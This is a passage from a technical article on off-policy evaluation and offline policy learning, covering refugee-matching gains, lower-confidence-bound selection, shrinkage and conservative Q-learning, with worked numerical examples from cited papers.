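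Of the 55 papers, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. Twenty-five defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, and 19 by citing its stability. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nine gave confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of the intervals accounted for the policy having been optimised.

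The search favoured papers whose abstracts reported an improvement, so the proportion may be lower among other papers. The survey also doesn't show how many of the 53 results are wrong, because a model-based estimate can be correct and checking it requires another source of evidence.

### What remains of the refugee gains

Before publishing their criticism, Bastani and colleagues sent it to both refugee-matching teams. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. They re-evaluated the US placements from the 2018 study with methods that don't depend entirely on the model. Weighting is reasonable here because the agency had placed free cases without regard to where they were likely to find work. The employment rate under the actual placements was 33.7%.

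| Evaluation method | Estimated gain, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2 | not given |
| Importance weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Doubly robust, with weights based on how often the two placements agreed | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

The gain estimated without an outcome model is slightly larger than the 2018 figure, so this estimate gives no sign that the figure was inflated. But the interval runs from a slight loss to more than double the 2018 figure, so the data don't rule out a much smaller gain.

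Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis in ten setups, with older and newer data, different models, and small cities treated separately or as a group. The weighted gains were all positive, from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and six of the ten intervals excluded zero. The setups use many of the same refugees, so their results are not independent. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats each person's placement as a separate draw even though families moved together.

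Results depended heavily on the placement probabilities. In one setup, replacing the cities' historical shares with probabilities estimated from refugees' characteristics doubled the weighted gain from 8.9 to 17.8 points. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* found the same weakness in its simulated logs. With exact probabilities, weighted estimates were off by more than 10% in about 6% of test conditions. Estimating the probabilities raised that share to between 37% and 63%, but barely changed doubly robust estimates. Those logs were unusually hard to model, so estimating the probabilities may do less harm elsewhere.

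The original model did well here, even though a similar one predicted a 60% gain in the simulation where none existed. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation made the original model's predictions too similar across cities, so it could still find good placements while underestimating how much they helped. This is plausible, and it means that regularisation can bias the forecast in either direction. It created a false difference between cities in the ridge example and may have hidden part of a real one in the refugee data.

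The best evidence that matching can work comes from a randomised trial in Switzerland, which Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. Between 2020 and 2023, the migration authority randomly divided about 2,000 cases, each an individual or a family, into two groups. Placement officers saw a canton recommended by the algorithm for one group and a canton drawn at random, under the same quotas, for the other. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which method had produced the recommendation.

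Over the first three years, adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of months. The algorithm raised this share by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), or about 10%. In the 36th month, 44.8% of the comparison group had a job, and the algorithm added 4.6 points. The 2018 study had predicted an 11-point gain in Switzerland at a similar stage.

The shortfall doesn't measure the optimizer's curse alone, because the algorithm in the trial had fewer facts about each person, had to place cases as they arrived, and had to spread nationalities evenly across cantons. That last rule blocked many of the matches that could have produced gains in the 2018 version.

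The pandemic also made the model's training data a poor guide, and no reweighting of pre-pandemic records could have predicted the change in the labour market. For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the trial found no clear effect, and among the cantons that the model ranked highly, a better rank wasn't associated with higher employment. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points for the placements actually made, and the trial found 3.9. The researchers hadn't planned this split, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it suggests that a model-based forecast can be about right when conditions resemble those in its training data.

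An average gain also doesn't guarantee an improvement for every group of arrivals. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* argues that for some groups, existing matching methods could have led to lower employment than the agency's past policy.

### Choosing a policy whose gain can be confirmed

An agency that can't confirm the gain from one policy might do better with another policy. The search in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* weighs the expected improvement against the expected *z-score*, the improvement divided by the standard error of its weighted estimate.

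With one treatment and a control, the solution is simple. Suppose the behaviour policy treats person $n$ with probability $\pi_{0,n}$. The new probability is

$$\pi_n=\pi_{0,n}+c\,\frac{\tau_n}{\eta_n}$$

until it reaches 0 or 1. Here $\tau_n$ is the person's expected benefit from treatment, and $\eta_n$ is the variance of the weighted estimate of that benefit. If two people would benefit equally but one has four times the variance, that person's probability moves a quarter as far. Raising $c$ produces a larger expected improvement but, beyond a certain point, a lower z-score. People whose probability doesn't change have no effect on the estimated difference between the policies, so leaving the noisiest cases alone makes the remaining improvement easier to detect.

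The paper tries this on an experiment that tested 22 text messages about flu vaccination on some 680,000 pharmacy patients. The standard approach picks the message with the highest predicted effect for each patient. The model predicted that this would increase vaccinations by 20%, but a weighted estimate from about 203,000 held-out patients was only 3.5% and not statistically significant. An inference-aware policy also had an estimated gain of about 3.5%, which was significant at the 95% level. For many patients, this policy picked at random among several messages, which kept it closer to the original experiment.

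This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should. The paper singles out that policy because it passed the significance test on the held-out patients, and searching a range of policies for one that passes is another form of selection. Choosing $c$ beforehand with the paper's formula would avoid this problem.

A refugee simulation in the same paper is more convincing. When placement made no difference, the model still predicted large gains, but none of the inference-aware policies passed the test. When people differed slightly in which cities suited them, the standard policy failed the test, while some inference-aware policies achieved gains similar to the standard policy's and passed at the 99% level. But the simulation had about 9,500 refugees for testing, and an agency with 1,000 would find it much harder to confirm any gains.

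The policy with the highest expected z-score usually makes small changes to existing practice. It tends to reduce the use of bad options before relying fully on the best one. This is sensible when an agency needs proof of improvement, but it can miss a larger gain that the records are too few to confirm.

The policy and the evaluation still need separate data. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* tested learning a policy from all the records and then cross-fitting only the outcome model, so that each person's prediction comes from a model fitted without their record. The resulting estimates were more optimistic than those from an ordinary doubly robust evaluation. The policy had still learned from the same outcomes used to judge it.

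Cross-fitting the policy itself worked much better, because the analyst then evaluates each policy only on records that weren't used to learn it. Across eight settings with known effects, this reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, although seven of the eight used data on the same people. But the analyst evaluates a slightly different policy on each part of the data, so the average estimate describes how well the learning procedure works, not how well the final policy learned from all the records would work. An agency that wants an estimate for the exact policy it will use still has to keep some records out of the learning altogether.

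## A rarely tried option: choosing by lower confidence bound

An estimate from 23 refugees is noisy, but one from a single record is far noisier and so more likely to be the highest by luck. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with one option that always pays 1/2 and another that pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Suppose a log of 500 records contains the first option 499 times and the second once, and the second happened to pay that one time. The estimates are then 1/2 and 1, so the worse option has the higher estimate.

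With one rare option, this happens a quarter of the time. With ten such options, each tried once, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them yielded a reward, and the highest estimate then belongs to an option worth only 1/4. A longer log doesn't fix this if it still contains rarely tried options. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any log size of 500 records or more, there is a problem in which choosing the highest estimate loses almost 0.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the best option makes up more than 90% of the log.

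Their remedy is to choose the option with the highest *lower confidence bound* (LCB), which is the estimate minus a margin that grows as records become scarce. If option $i$ has the estimate $V_i$ from $n_i$ records, and there are $k$ options, the bound is

$$L_i=V_i-w_i,\qquad w_i=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2k/\delta)}{2n_i}}$$

The margin $w_i$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance of an error of $w$ or more is at most $2e^{-2nw^2}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta/k$ and solving for $w$ gives the margin. The chance that any of the $k$ estimates is off by more than its margin is then at most $\delta$. Rashidinejad and colleagues set $\delta$ to one divided by the number of records, here 1/500.

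| | Records | Estimate | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known option | 499 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Rare option | 1 | 1.00 | 1.95 | −0.95 |

The rule picks the known option by a wide margin. No reward is below zero, so the rare option's bound of −0.95 gives no information about its value and only ranks it last.

If the rare option's true mean reward were 0.9, the log could look exactly the same, and the rule would still choose the known option, losing an average of 0.4 per decision. In a log of 500 records, the rare option would need about 16, with an average reward of 0.9, before its lower bound exceeded the known option's. Even if every reward were 1, it would need 11. If the behaviour policy tries the rare option only once in every 500 decisions, the log has to grow to about 16,000 records. This is because $\delta$ shrinks as the log grows, so the option then needs 32 records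 instead of 16.

### What the rule guarantees

Suppose every estimate is within its margin of the truth. As before, $\mu_i$ is the true value of option $i$, $b$ is the best option and $c$ is the chosen one, which now has the highest lower bound. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mu_b-\mu_c&\le\mu_b-L_c&&\text{because }L_c\le\mu_c\\&\le\mu_b-L_b&&\text{because }L_c\ge L_b\\&\le 2w_b&&\text{because }V_b\ge\mu_b-w_b\end{aligned}$$

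Regret is at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates the best option, which is at most twice that option's margin, or 0.17 in the original example. When we choose the highest raw estimate instead, regret is only guaranteed to be at most twice the largest error on the whole list, and an estimate based on a single record can be wrong by almost the full range of rewards.

Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, apply the same argument to whole policies. It works for any estimate that never exceeds a policy's true value, and the guarantee improves as the estimate for the best policy gets closer to its true value.

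The proof depends on an asymmetry that Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) describe in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Overestimating a single bad option can cause it to be chosen, whereas underestimating an option does little harm as long as another good option has a reasonably accurate estimate. Pessimism makes underestimates more common in order to avoid overestimates.

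The proof also works with any option $j$ in place of $b$, so the chosen option is at most $2w_j$ worse than $j$. This guarantee is strong if $j has plenty of records. If $j$ is the rare option, $2w_j$ is 3.9, which is useless because no loss can exceed 1. The rule can therefore choose an option worth 0.5 over a rare one worth 0.9 and still satisfy its guarantee.

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this coverage with a *coverage coefficient*, $C^*$. For a single choice among options, it is one divided by the best option's share of the log. They prove that the average regret is at most about

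$$\sqrt{\frac{C^*}{N}}$$

for a log of $N$ records, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. Since $N/C^*$ is the number of records of the best option, this is the familiar rule that an error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. When the known option is best, $C^*$ is almost exactly 1. When the rare option is best, $C^*$ is 500, and the formula gives a regret of 1, the full range of rewards.

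For a policy that handles several situations, $C^*$ is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action to how often the log contains it. If the clinic's best policy is open surgery for everybody, the largest ratio is for small stones, where doctors chose open surgery 24.4% of the time, so $C^*$ is 1/0.244, or about 4.1. This is the same as the largest importance weight. If the best policy ever takes an action the doctors never took, $C^*$ is infinite.

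### How wide should the margin be?

A coefficient of 4.1 looks manageable, but the clinic shows how much can depend on the margin. Applying Hoeffding's margin to the four combinations of stone size and operation, with $\delta$ = 1/700, gives these lower bounds:

| | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Large stones | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The rule would choose keyhole surgery for small stones and open surgery for large ones, as the doctors usually did. This policy's estimated success rate is 80.0%, slightly below that of the doctors' actual practice. It loses the entire estimated improvement from giving everybody open surgery, even though the log contains 87 open operations on small stones, nearly all of them successful.

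Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the noisiest possible rewards, but outcomes that are nearly always successes vary much less. With margins of two standard errors, open surgery comes first for both sizes. The version of the rule that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse for several situations has a margin about 63 times as wide as Hoeffding's. That is fine for proving how regret shrinks as the log grows, but it would be useless to a clinic with 700 patients.

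Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, calculate the margin from the estimated variance of each policy's value. They subtract it from the estimate for the whole policy instead of penalising each action separately, and widen it when the class of candidate policies is more complex. The method requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities, but its guarantee depends on how well the log covers the best policy and holds however rare bad actions are. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case with the same coverage, and report that pessimism helped in tests on 33 real datasets.

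A lower confidence bound penalises options with few records, so an option that the behaviour policy rarely chose can still win if the log is large. If the behaviour policy chooses an action 1% of the time in a log of a million decisions, the log holds 10,000 records of it, and with two options the Hoeffding margin is only 0.03. An action that averaged 0.9 over those records would easily beat one worth 0.5. Buckman and colleagues contrast this with methods that penalise a policy for departing from the behaviour policy. The penalty in those methods doesn't depend on how many records support the departure, and they may never find the best policy even with unlimited data.

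### When optimism does just as well

Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that when there is only one situation and the best option makes up at most half the log ($C^*$ of 2 or more), no rule has a much lower worst-case regret than LCB. When the best option makes up more than half, choosing the most common option can be much better. For example, if the best option makes up two thirds of the log, this rule's average regret is below 0.003 after 100 records. No single setting of the LCB margin is optimal for both cases. With two or more situations, LCB is nearly optimal at every level of coverage.

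All these results assume a limit on $C^*$, so they compare rules only on problems where the log covers the best option to some degree. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, drop that assumption. They fix the number of records for each option and let any option be the best. They then compare rules that choose the highest value of

$$V_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

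A negative $\alpha$ gives a pessimistic rule like LCB, and zero gives the ordinary choice of the highest estimate. A positive $\alpha$ gives an optimistic rule, which favours options with few records. Xiao and colleagues prove that, as long as $\alpha$ isn't too far from zero, all three are *minimax optimal* up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no other rule has a much smaller worst-case regret.

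This is because the option with the fewest records ($n_{\min}$ of them) could be better or worse than the others by about $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, and we couldn't tell which from the data. A pessimist can lose by passing over it when it is better, and an optimist by choosing it when it is worse. With one record, as in the opening example, the possible loss is as large as the range of rewards, so a worst-case comparison can't separate sensible rules from silly ones.

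So the two papers are consistent. Pessimism has the better worst case if the log covers the best option, but not if the best option could be one that hardly anybody tried. Which case applies depends on how people chose their actions, and that can't be determined from the counts alone.

A stricter standard would require a rule to do nearly as well on every problem as the best minimax-optimal rule for that problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule can meet it. With two options worth 1 and 0, eight records of each, and noise with a standard deviation of one in each record, choosing the higher average is wrong 2.3% of the time. Adding half a unit to the first option's average before comparing them lowers the error rate to 0.13% if the first option is better but raises it to 15.9% if the second is, and nobody can know in advance which option to favor.

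The relative gap in error rates grows with more data. With 32 records of each option and a head start of a quarter of a unit, the neutral rule is wrong about 110 times as often as the rule that happens to favor the better option, but it is still wrong only about three times in 100,000. The theorem shows that no rule is best in every case, though the differences may be too small to matter for well-recorded options.

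The differences are large when some options have far more records than others. Suppose there are four options. Two are worth 0.2 and have 249 records each, and two are worth 0.9 and have one record each. LCB picks one of the bad options, because their bounds are about 0.07 and the good ones can't score above −1.04. An optimistic rule that adds the margin instead of subtracting it picks a good option, and would do so even if both trials had failed. This rule favors options with few records, whether they are good or bad, so in the opening example it would pick the option worth 1/4 even if its single trial had failed.

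### Why pessimism usually does better

Xiao and colleagues still find that pessimism is the better choice on most problems. Suppose that $m$ of the $k$ options have unlimited records and the rest have one each. The regret guarantee for LCB then depends on the best option with unlimited records, while the guarantee for optimism depends on the worst option with one record, because an optimist might pick it. LCB has the better guarantee unless every option with unlimited records is worse than every option with one record.

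There is only one way to arrange that. If every set of $m$ recorded options is equally likely, the chance that LCB has the better guarantee is therefore

$$1-\frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}$$

This is 1/2 with two options, one of them recorded, 5/6 with four options, two of them recorded, and 251/252 with ten options, five of them recorded. Guarantees can be loose, so Xiao and colleagues also simulated the rules' actual performance on up to 10,000 problems for each number of options. The share of problems on which LCB was the best of the three rules quickly approached one as the number of options grew.

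Despite these figures, LCB misses the best option at least half the time when five of ten options are recorded at random, because that is how often the best one is unrecorded. But the recorded five include at least one of the top two 78% of the time, so the best recorded option is usually quite good. An optimistic rule may choose any of the unrecorded options.

The calculation also assumes that whether an option has records is unrelated to how good it is. If experienced people chose the actions, good options are probably overrepresented in the records, and the case for pessimism is stronger. But the one arrangement that favours optimism could be much more likely than 1 in 252 if everyone avoided a good option for the same reason, such as its cost or a mistaken theory.

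Buckman and colleagues give another reason to expect pessimism to do well. They argue that most real tasks have a huge number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and too little data to evaluate most of them. With so many poorly measured policies, some will have estimates that are far too high, and those policies are probably bad. This argument applies to policies that are picked out by errors in their estimates, and is weaker against an untried policy that somebody proposes for a good reason.

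Xiao and colleagues also propose a standard that favors pessimism. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value if you already knew which option was best. By this measure, LCB is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. Missing the best option therefore counts heavily when that option has thousands of records, but little when it has only one.

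A rule can meet this standard and still make the mistake that worries us, which is passing over a rarely tried option worth 0.9. Xiao and colleagues write that their result "only provides a characterization of pessimism". It describes the problems for which LCB is a good rule, but someone who cares about missed opportunities has no obvious reason to adopt LCB.

Optimism has a much better justification when the decision maker can keep experimenting. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, use upper confidence bounds to introduce learning from new trials and lower ones to introduce learning from a fixed log. If an optimist tries a bad option, the result lowers that option's estimate and the next choice improves, but with a fixed log there is no next choice. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) starts from a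 log and allows some new trials. It describes LCB doing badly in a familiar case, where the best option has the fewest records and all the others give fixed rewards.

### Lower bounds and shrinkage

Shrinkage towards a prior mean also lowers a surprisingly high estimate based on few records. In the earlier example, with a prior mean of 8 and $t=3$, shrinkage ranked option A (an estimate of 10 with $s=1$) above option B (12 with $s=6$), by 9.8 to 8.8. LCB also ranks A higher, because subtracting two standard errors leaves 8 for A and 0 for B.

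But suppose there is good evidence that options like B are worth 11 on average, while options like A are still worth 8. B's corrected value is then 11 + 0.2 × (12 − 11) = 11.2. A's is still 9.8, so shrinkage now picks B. LCB still picks A, because its bounds use only the estimates and their errors.

Putting the prior into the lower bound doesn't necessarily change this. After shrinkage, the remaining uncertainty about each option has a standard deviation of

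$$\frac{ts}{\sqrt{t^2+s^2}}$$

which is 0.95 for A and 2.68 for B. Subtracting two of these leaves 7.9 for A and 5.8 for B. The corrected values already allow for the optimizer's curse, so bias is no longer a reason to prefer A. B is worth 1.4 more on average and has about a 69% chance of being better. Someone who still chooses A is paying 1.4 for a smaller chance of a bad result.

That loss may be worth accepting if a value below 8 would be a disaster, since A has about a 3% chance of falling below 8 and B has about a 12% chance. Pessimism is therefore an attitude to risk as well as a correction for bias. Xiao and colleagues note that choosing by the worst case also follows from axioms that Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed in 1989 for people who dislike uncertainty. Someone who only wants the highest value on average has no reason to accept those axioms.

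*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* used simulations to compare greedy and pessimistic choices based on the same Bayesian estimates. Over many problems drawn from the prior, the greedy choices did better on average.

Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, go further and argue that LCB is the wrong tool for reducing regret. In a simple version of their example, one option is certainly worth 0, and the values of nine others each have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, given the data. LCB with a margin wider than two standard deviations picks the certain option, although each of the others has a 98% chance of being better. The best of the nine is worth about 3.5 on average, so the average regret is about 3.5 for the certain option and 1.5 for any of the others. In their simulations, no margin they tried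 for an established LCB method did better than choosing the highest corrected value. They do recommend LCB when the aim is to maximize a low percentile of the possible values.

All of these comparisons assume that shrinkage uses the right prior. Suppose B's prior mean should have been 8 rather than 11. Choosing B then loses 1.0 on average, while choosing A loses 1.4 on average if 11 is right. Someone should still pick B if, after seeing the estimates, they think the chance that 11 is right is above about 42%. Below that, A is the better choice even for someone who doesn't mind risk. LCB doesn't require a prior, but the width of its margin can matter just as much, as the clinic example shows.

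A lower bound is usually too low as a forecast, unlike a corrected value based on the right prior. In the opening example, it is 0.41 for an option that always yields 0.5. An organisation that budgets with lower bounds will rarely be disappointed, but it may turn down projects that are worth their cost.

Uncertainty about an average also differs from variation in individual outcomes. If an operation cures exactly half of its patients, the lower bound on its cure rate will be close to 0.5 given enough records, however badly the other half fare. *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) accounts for both by estimating the full distribution of a policy's outcomes, scoring it with a measure of risk, and subtracting a margin for estimation error. The three-line proof still works, so the loss depends only on how accurately the data describe the best policy's outcomes.

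Someone who wants protection against the worst case could maximise the worst possible value or minimise the worst possible regret. Jiang and Xie point out that these can lead to different choices, and treat the decision between them as a matter of preference. Suppose a known option is worth 0.5 and an untried one could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The known option has the higher worst-case value, but the worst-case regret is 0.5 for both, and choosing between them by coin toss reduces it to 0.25. If the known option were worth only 0.4, its worst-case regret would be 0.6 and the untried option's would be 0.4. A cautious person who most wanted to avoid missing something better would then choose the untried option.

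## Conservative Q-learning: penalising unsupported actions over many steps

Placing a refugee or choosing an operation is a single decision with a single outcome, but driving a robot or pricing stock over a season takes many decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy for such a sequence from logged data, with no new trials. Most methods estimate *Q-values*, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy afterwards.

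The log may not contain a single run that continues in the best way from $s$, so Q-learning builds the estimate from individual steps. For each logged step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The discount $\gamma$, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The maximum runs over every action available in $s'$, including those missing from the log. So Q-learning picks the highest of several uncertain estimates at every step, then uses that estimate as data for the step before.

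### How an overestimate spreads backwards

Suppose a task has ten steps with three actions each. Every true reward is zero, the three actions at each step lead to the same next state, and each estimated reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of one. At the last step, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average, as in the three-option example. Q-learning adds that 0.85 to all three targets at the step before, and taking the maximum there adds another 0.85 on average. Without discounting, the first state has an estimated value of 8.5 on average and a true value of zero.

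Unsupported actions do more damage because no record corrects their estimated values. In a table of Q-values, an action missing from the log keeps its initial value. If that value is 10, the state before it gets a value of about 9.9, and the one before that about 9.8. The learned policy therefore leads towards the unlogged action from many steps away.

*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) expresses the error at one step as a local error plus $\gamma$ times the average error at the next step. If every step adds the same local error $e$, the total approaches $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100e$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

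With a neural network, the error can grow without limit. Suppose the only logged action in a state gives no reward and leads back to the same state, and the network's shared weights always make an unlogged action's estimated value 1.2 times that of the logged one. If the logged action starts with a value of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, each update multiplies that value by 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.19, and after 50 updates it is about 5,500. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) report a similar overestimate in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated one-legged robot called the hopper. They trained two networks and used the lower of their estimates, a standard precaution, but the policy's predicted value was still about 26 trillion too high. With twenty networks, it was 885,000 too high.

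More data or a better network may not solve this. Che (2025) explains in *A Tutorial* that in ordinary prediction a model only has to represent the true answers, while here it must also represent the targets computed from its own estimates. A more flexible model can represent more true answers and still fail to represent those targets. Che also lists a setting where no algorithm can reliably learn a good policy from a reasonable amount of data, even though the data cover every policy and the model can represent every policy's value.

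### Subtracting a margin at every step

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the lower confidence bound to sequences. Their *pessimistic value iteration* starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$ it computes

$$\hat Q_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\hat{\mathbb E}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big]-\Gamma_h(s,a),\qquad \hat V_h(s)=\max\Big\{0,\;\max_a\hat Q_h(s,a)\Big\}$$

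The hats mark averages from the log. When there are few enough states to count how often each one appears, the margin $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ is a constant divided by the square root of the number of times the log contains action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$.

Suppose a learner first goes left or right, and the log has 100 records of each choice. On the left, the only action has 100 records and an average reward of 0.6. On the right, one action has 100 records and an average reward of 0.5, and another has a single record with a reward of 1. Ordinary Q-learning goes right, because the single record makes that side look worth 1. Now suppose the learner subtracts $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimated value of each action, where $n$ is the action's number of records. The left side is then worth 0.5. The two actions on the right are worth 0.4 and 0, so that side is worth 0.4. Subtracting another 0.1 for the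 first step leaves 0.4 for going left and 0.3 for going right, so the learner goes left and the single record no longer affects its first decision.

To see what the margins achieve, let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the amount by which an estimate falls short of its correct one-step target. It is negative when the estimate is too high. Jin and colleagues show that if the learned policy $\hat\pi$ always takes the action with the highest estimate, its loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

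$$V^{*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]\;-\;\sum_h\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]$$

Without margins, the learned policy tends to go where estimates are too high. There $\iota_h$ is negative, so subtracting it increases the possible loss. Jin and colleagues call this part "spurious correlation". If the margins are wide enough, $\iota_h$ is never negative and never more than $2\Gamma_h$. Subtracting the last sum then cannot increase the loss, which is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. This is the earlier one-step guarantee added up over the steps, and it holds however little data the log has away from that path.

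But if the log has little data along the best path, pessimism can't make up for it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a tree with one best ending, which the log doesn't include. With two choices at each of 20 steps, such a tree has over a million endings, and the log can't show which first choice leads to the best one. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, calls coverage the binding constraint in offline learning. When the best policy takes steps that the data never contain, no method can guarantee improvement without further assumptions.

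### The three terms of conservative Q-learning

Counting records doesn't work for a robot, since its joints are almost never in exactly the same position twice. *Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) needs no counts. Kumar and colleagues train a network to make the following sum as small as possible, with all averages taken over the log:

$$\alpha\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb E\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big]}_{\text{pushes high values down}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[Q(s,a)\big]}_{\text{raises logged actions}}\Big)+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{Bellman error}}$$

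The *Bellman error* is the ordinary Q-learning part of the loss. Minimising it moves the estimated value of each logged action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It has no direct effect on unlogged actions, because the log has no targets for them.

The logarithm is a smooth version of a maximum. If three actions have Q-values of 5, 5 and 10, it comes to 10.01, and about 99% of the downward push falls on the action valued at 10. The penalty therefore mostly lowers the value of whichever action currently looks best, which is the one most likely to be overestimated.

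The middle term raises the values of the actions in the log. If the action valued at 10 is also the one people usually took, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel. If that action never appears in the log, nothing offsets the downward push. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of both pushes.

The effect is easiest to calculate in a table. Replace the logarithm by an average in which each action has probability $m$, and let $b$ be the action's share of the log in that state. The part of the sum that involves this action's value $Q$ is

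$$\alpha(m-b)\,Q+\tfrac12\,b\,(Q-T)^2$$

where $T$ is the ordinary target. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q=T-\alpha\Big(\frac{m}{b}-1\Big)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $m=0.5$, the estimated value of an action logged 1% of the time falls by 0.1 × (50 − 1) = 4.9, while that of an action logged 99% of the time rises by about 0.05.

So CQL can overestimate an individual Q-value even with perfect data. What it bounds from below is the value of the policy, as long as $m$ is the policy's own probability of each action. The average penalty under the policy $\pi$ is then

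$$\alpha\sum_a\pi(a)\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)}-1\Big)=\alpha\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-b(a))^2}{b(a)}$$

which is never negative. For a policy that takes the two actions equally often, it is 2.43. Kumar and colleagues also give a version without the middle term, which bounds every Q-value but is more pessimistic than it needs to be. On three hopper datasets, CQL underestimated its policies' true returns by between 7 and 43, and the stricter version by between 23 and 157.

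The proof holds only if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh sampling error. It covers tables, linear models and some neural networks under special conditions. For the deep networks used in practice, the hopper measurements are encouraging but not a guarantee.

Underestimates also spread backwards to earlier steps. Rawat gives a small example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. The log has 40 records of each combination except replacement at high mileage. Replacement is the best choice at high mileage, with a true value of 4.31 against 4.08 for keeping the engine. CQL estimated the value of this missing action at −2.78, and only a tiny extra penalty on large coefficients kept the estimate from falling indefinitely. It also valued keeping a low-mileage engine at 3.45 instead of 5.35, partly because the best later action was missing from the log.

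Q-learning without pessimism valued the missing action, replacing a high-mileage engine, at zero and made the same wrong choice. But the log had 40 replacements at low mileage, which CQL valued at 2.61, compared with 2.00 for keeping a high-mileage engine. In this model, replacing an engine is worth the same at any mileage, because the owner ends up with a new engine either way. An owner who knew this could have used the low-mileage value for the missing action and chosen correctly.

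### Stitching: a route nobody took

Offline learning can still find a policy better than any run in the log. Suppose 90 logged trips go from A to B and on to a dead end, for a reward of 0. Another 10 start at D, pass through B and reach C, for a reward of 1. No logged trip goes from A to C.

Q-learning first assigns a value of 1 to going from B to C. Going from A to B is then worth $\gamma$ × 1, or 0.99, although every logged trip that started at A earned no reward. The learned policy goes from A to B and then to C, using two steps that are both in the log, which researchers call *stitching*. A policy that copied the log's frequencies would go from B to C only 10% of the time.

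How far CQL goes along with this depends on $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues prove that the tabular version maximises the estimated return minus the average penalty above at every step the policy visits. If C has a share $b$ of the logged departures from B, the best probability of going there is

$$p=b+\frac{b(1-b)}{2\alpha}$$

up to a maximum of 1. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $b=0.1$, this is 55%. If a quarter of the logged trips had gone to C, the policy would always go there. If only 1% had, it would go there 6% of the time.

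The formula does not include the number of records. This is the weakness that Buckman and colleagues found in methods that penalise departures from the behaviour policy. With a million trips through B, 10,000 of them to C, the answer would still be 6%. Kumar and colleagues note that the $\alpha$ needed for the lower bound shrinks as data accumulate, so the user could lower it. Here $\alpha$ would have to fall to about 0.005 before the policy always went to C.

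Penalties also add up along a route. A policy that always takes an action with a 50% share of the log incurs a penalty of 0.1 per step when $\alpha=0.1$, or 2.0 over 20 steps. A long stitched route therefore has to look much better than ordinary practice to be chosen, even when every step is common.

Stitching relies on B being the same state for everybody who passes through it. If travellers from D could enter C only because they carried a key, and the log doesn't record keys, the stitched policy will send people from A to a locked door. Every step it recommends is in the log, so a penalty on rare actions wouldn't prevent this.

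### The 2020 results and later comparisons

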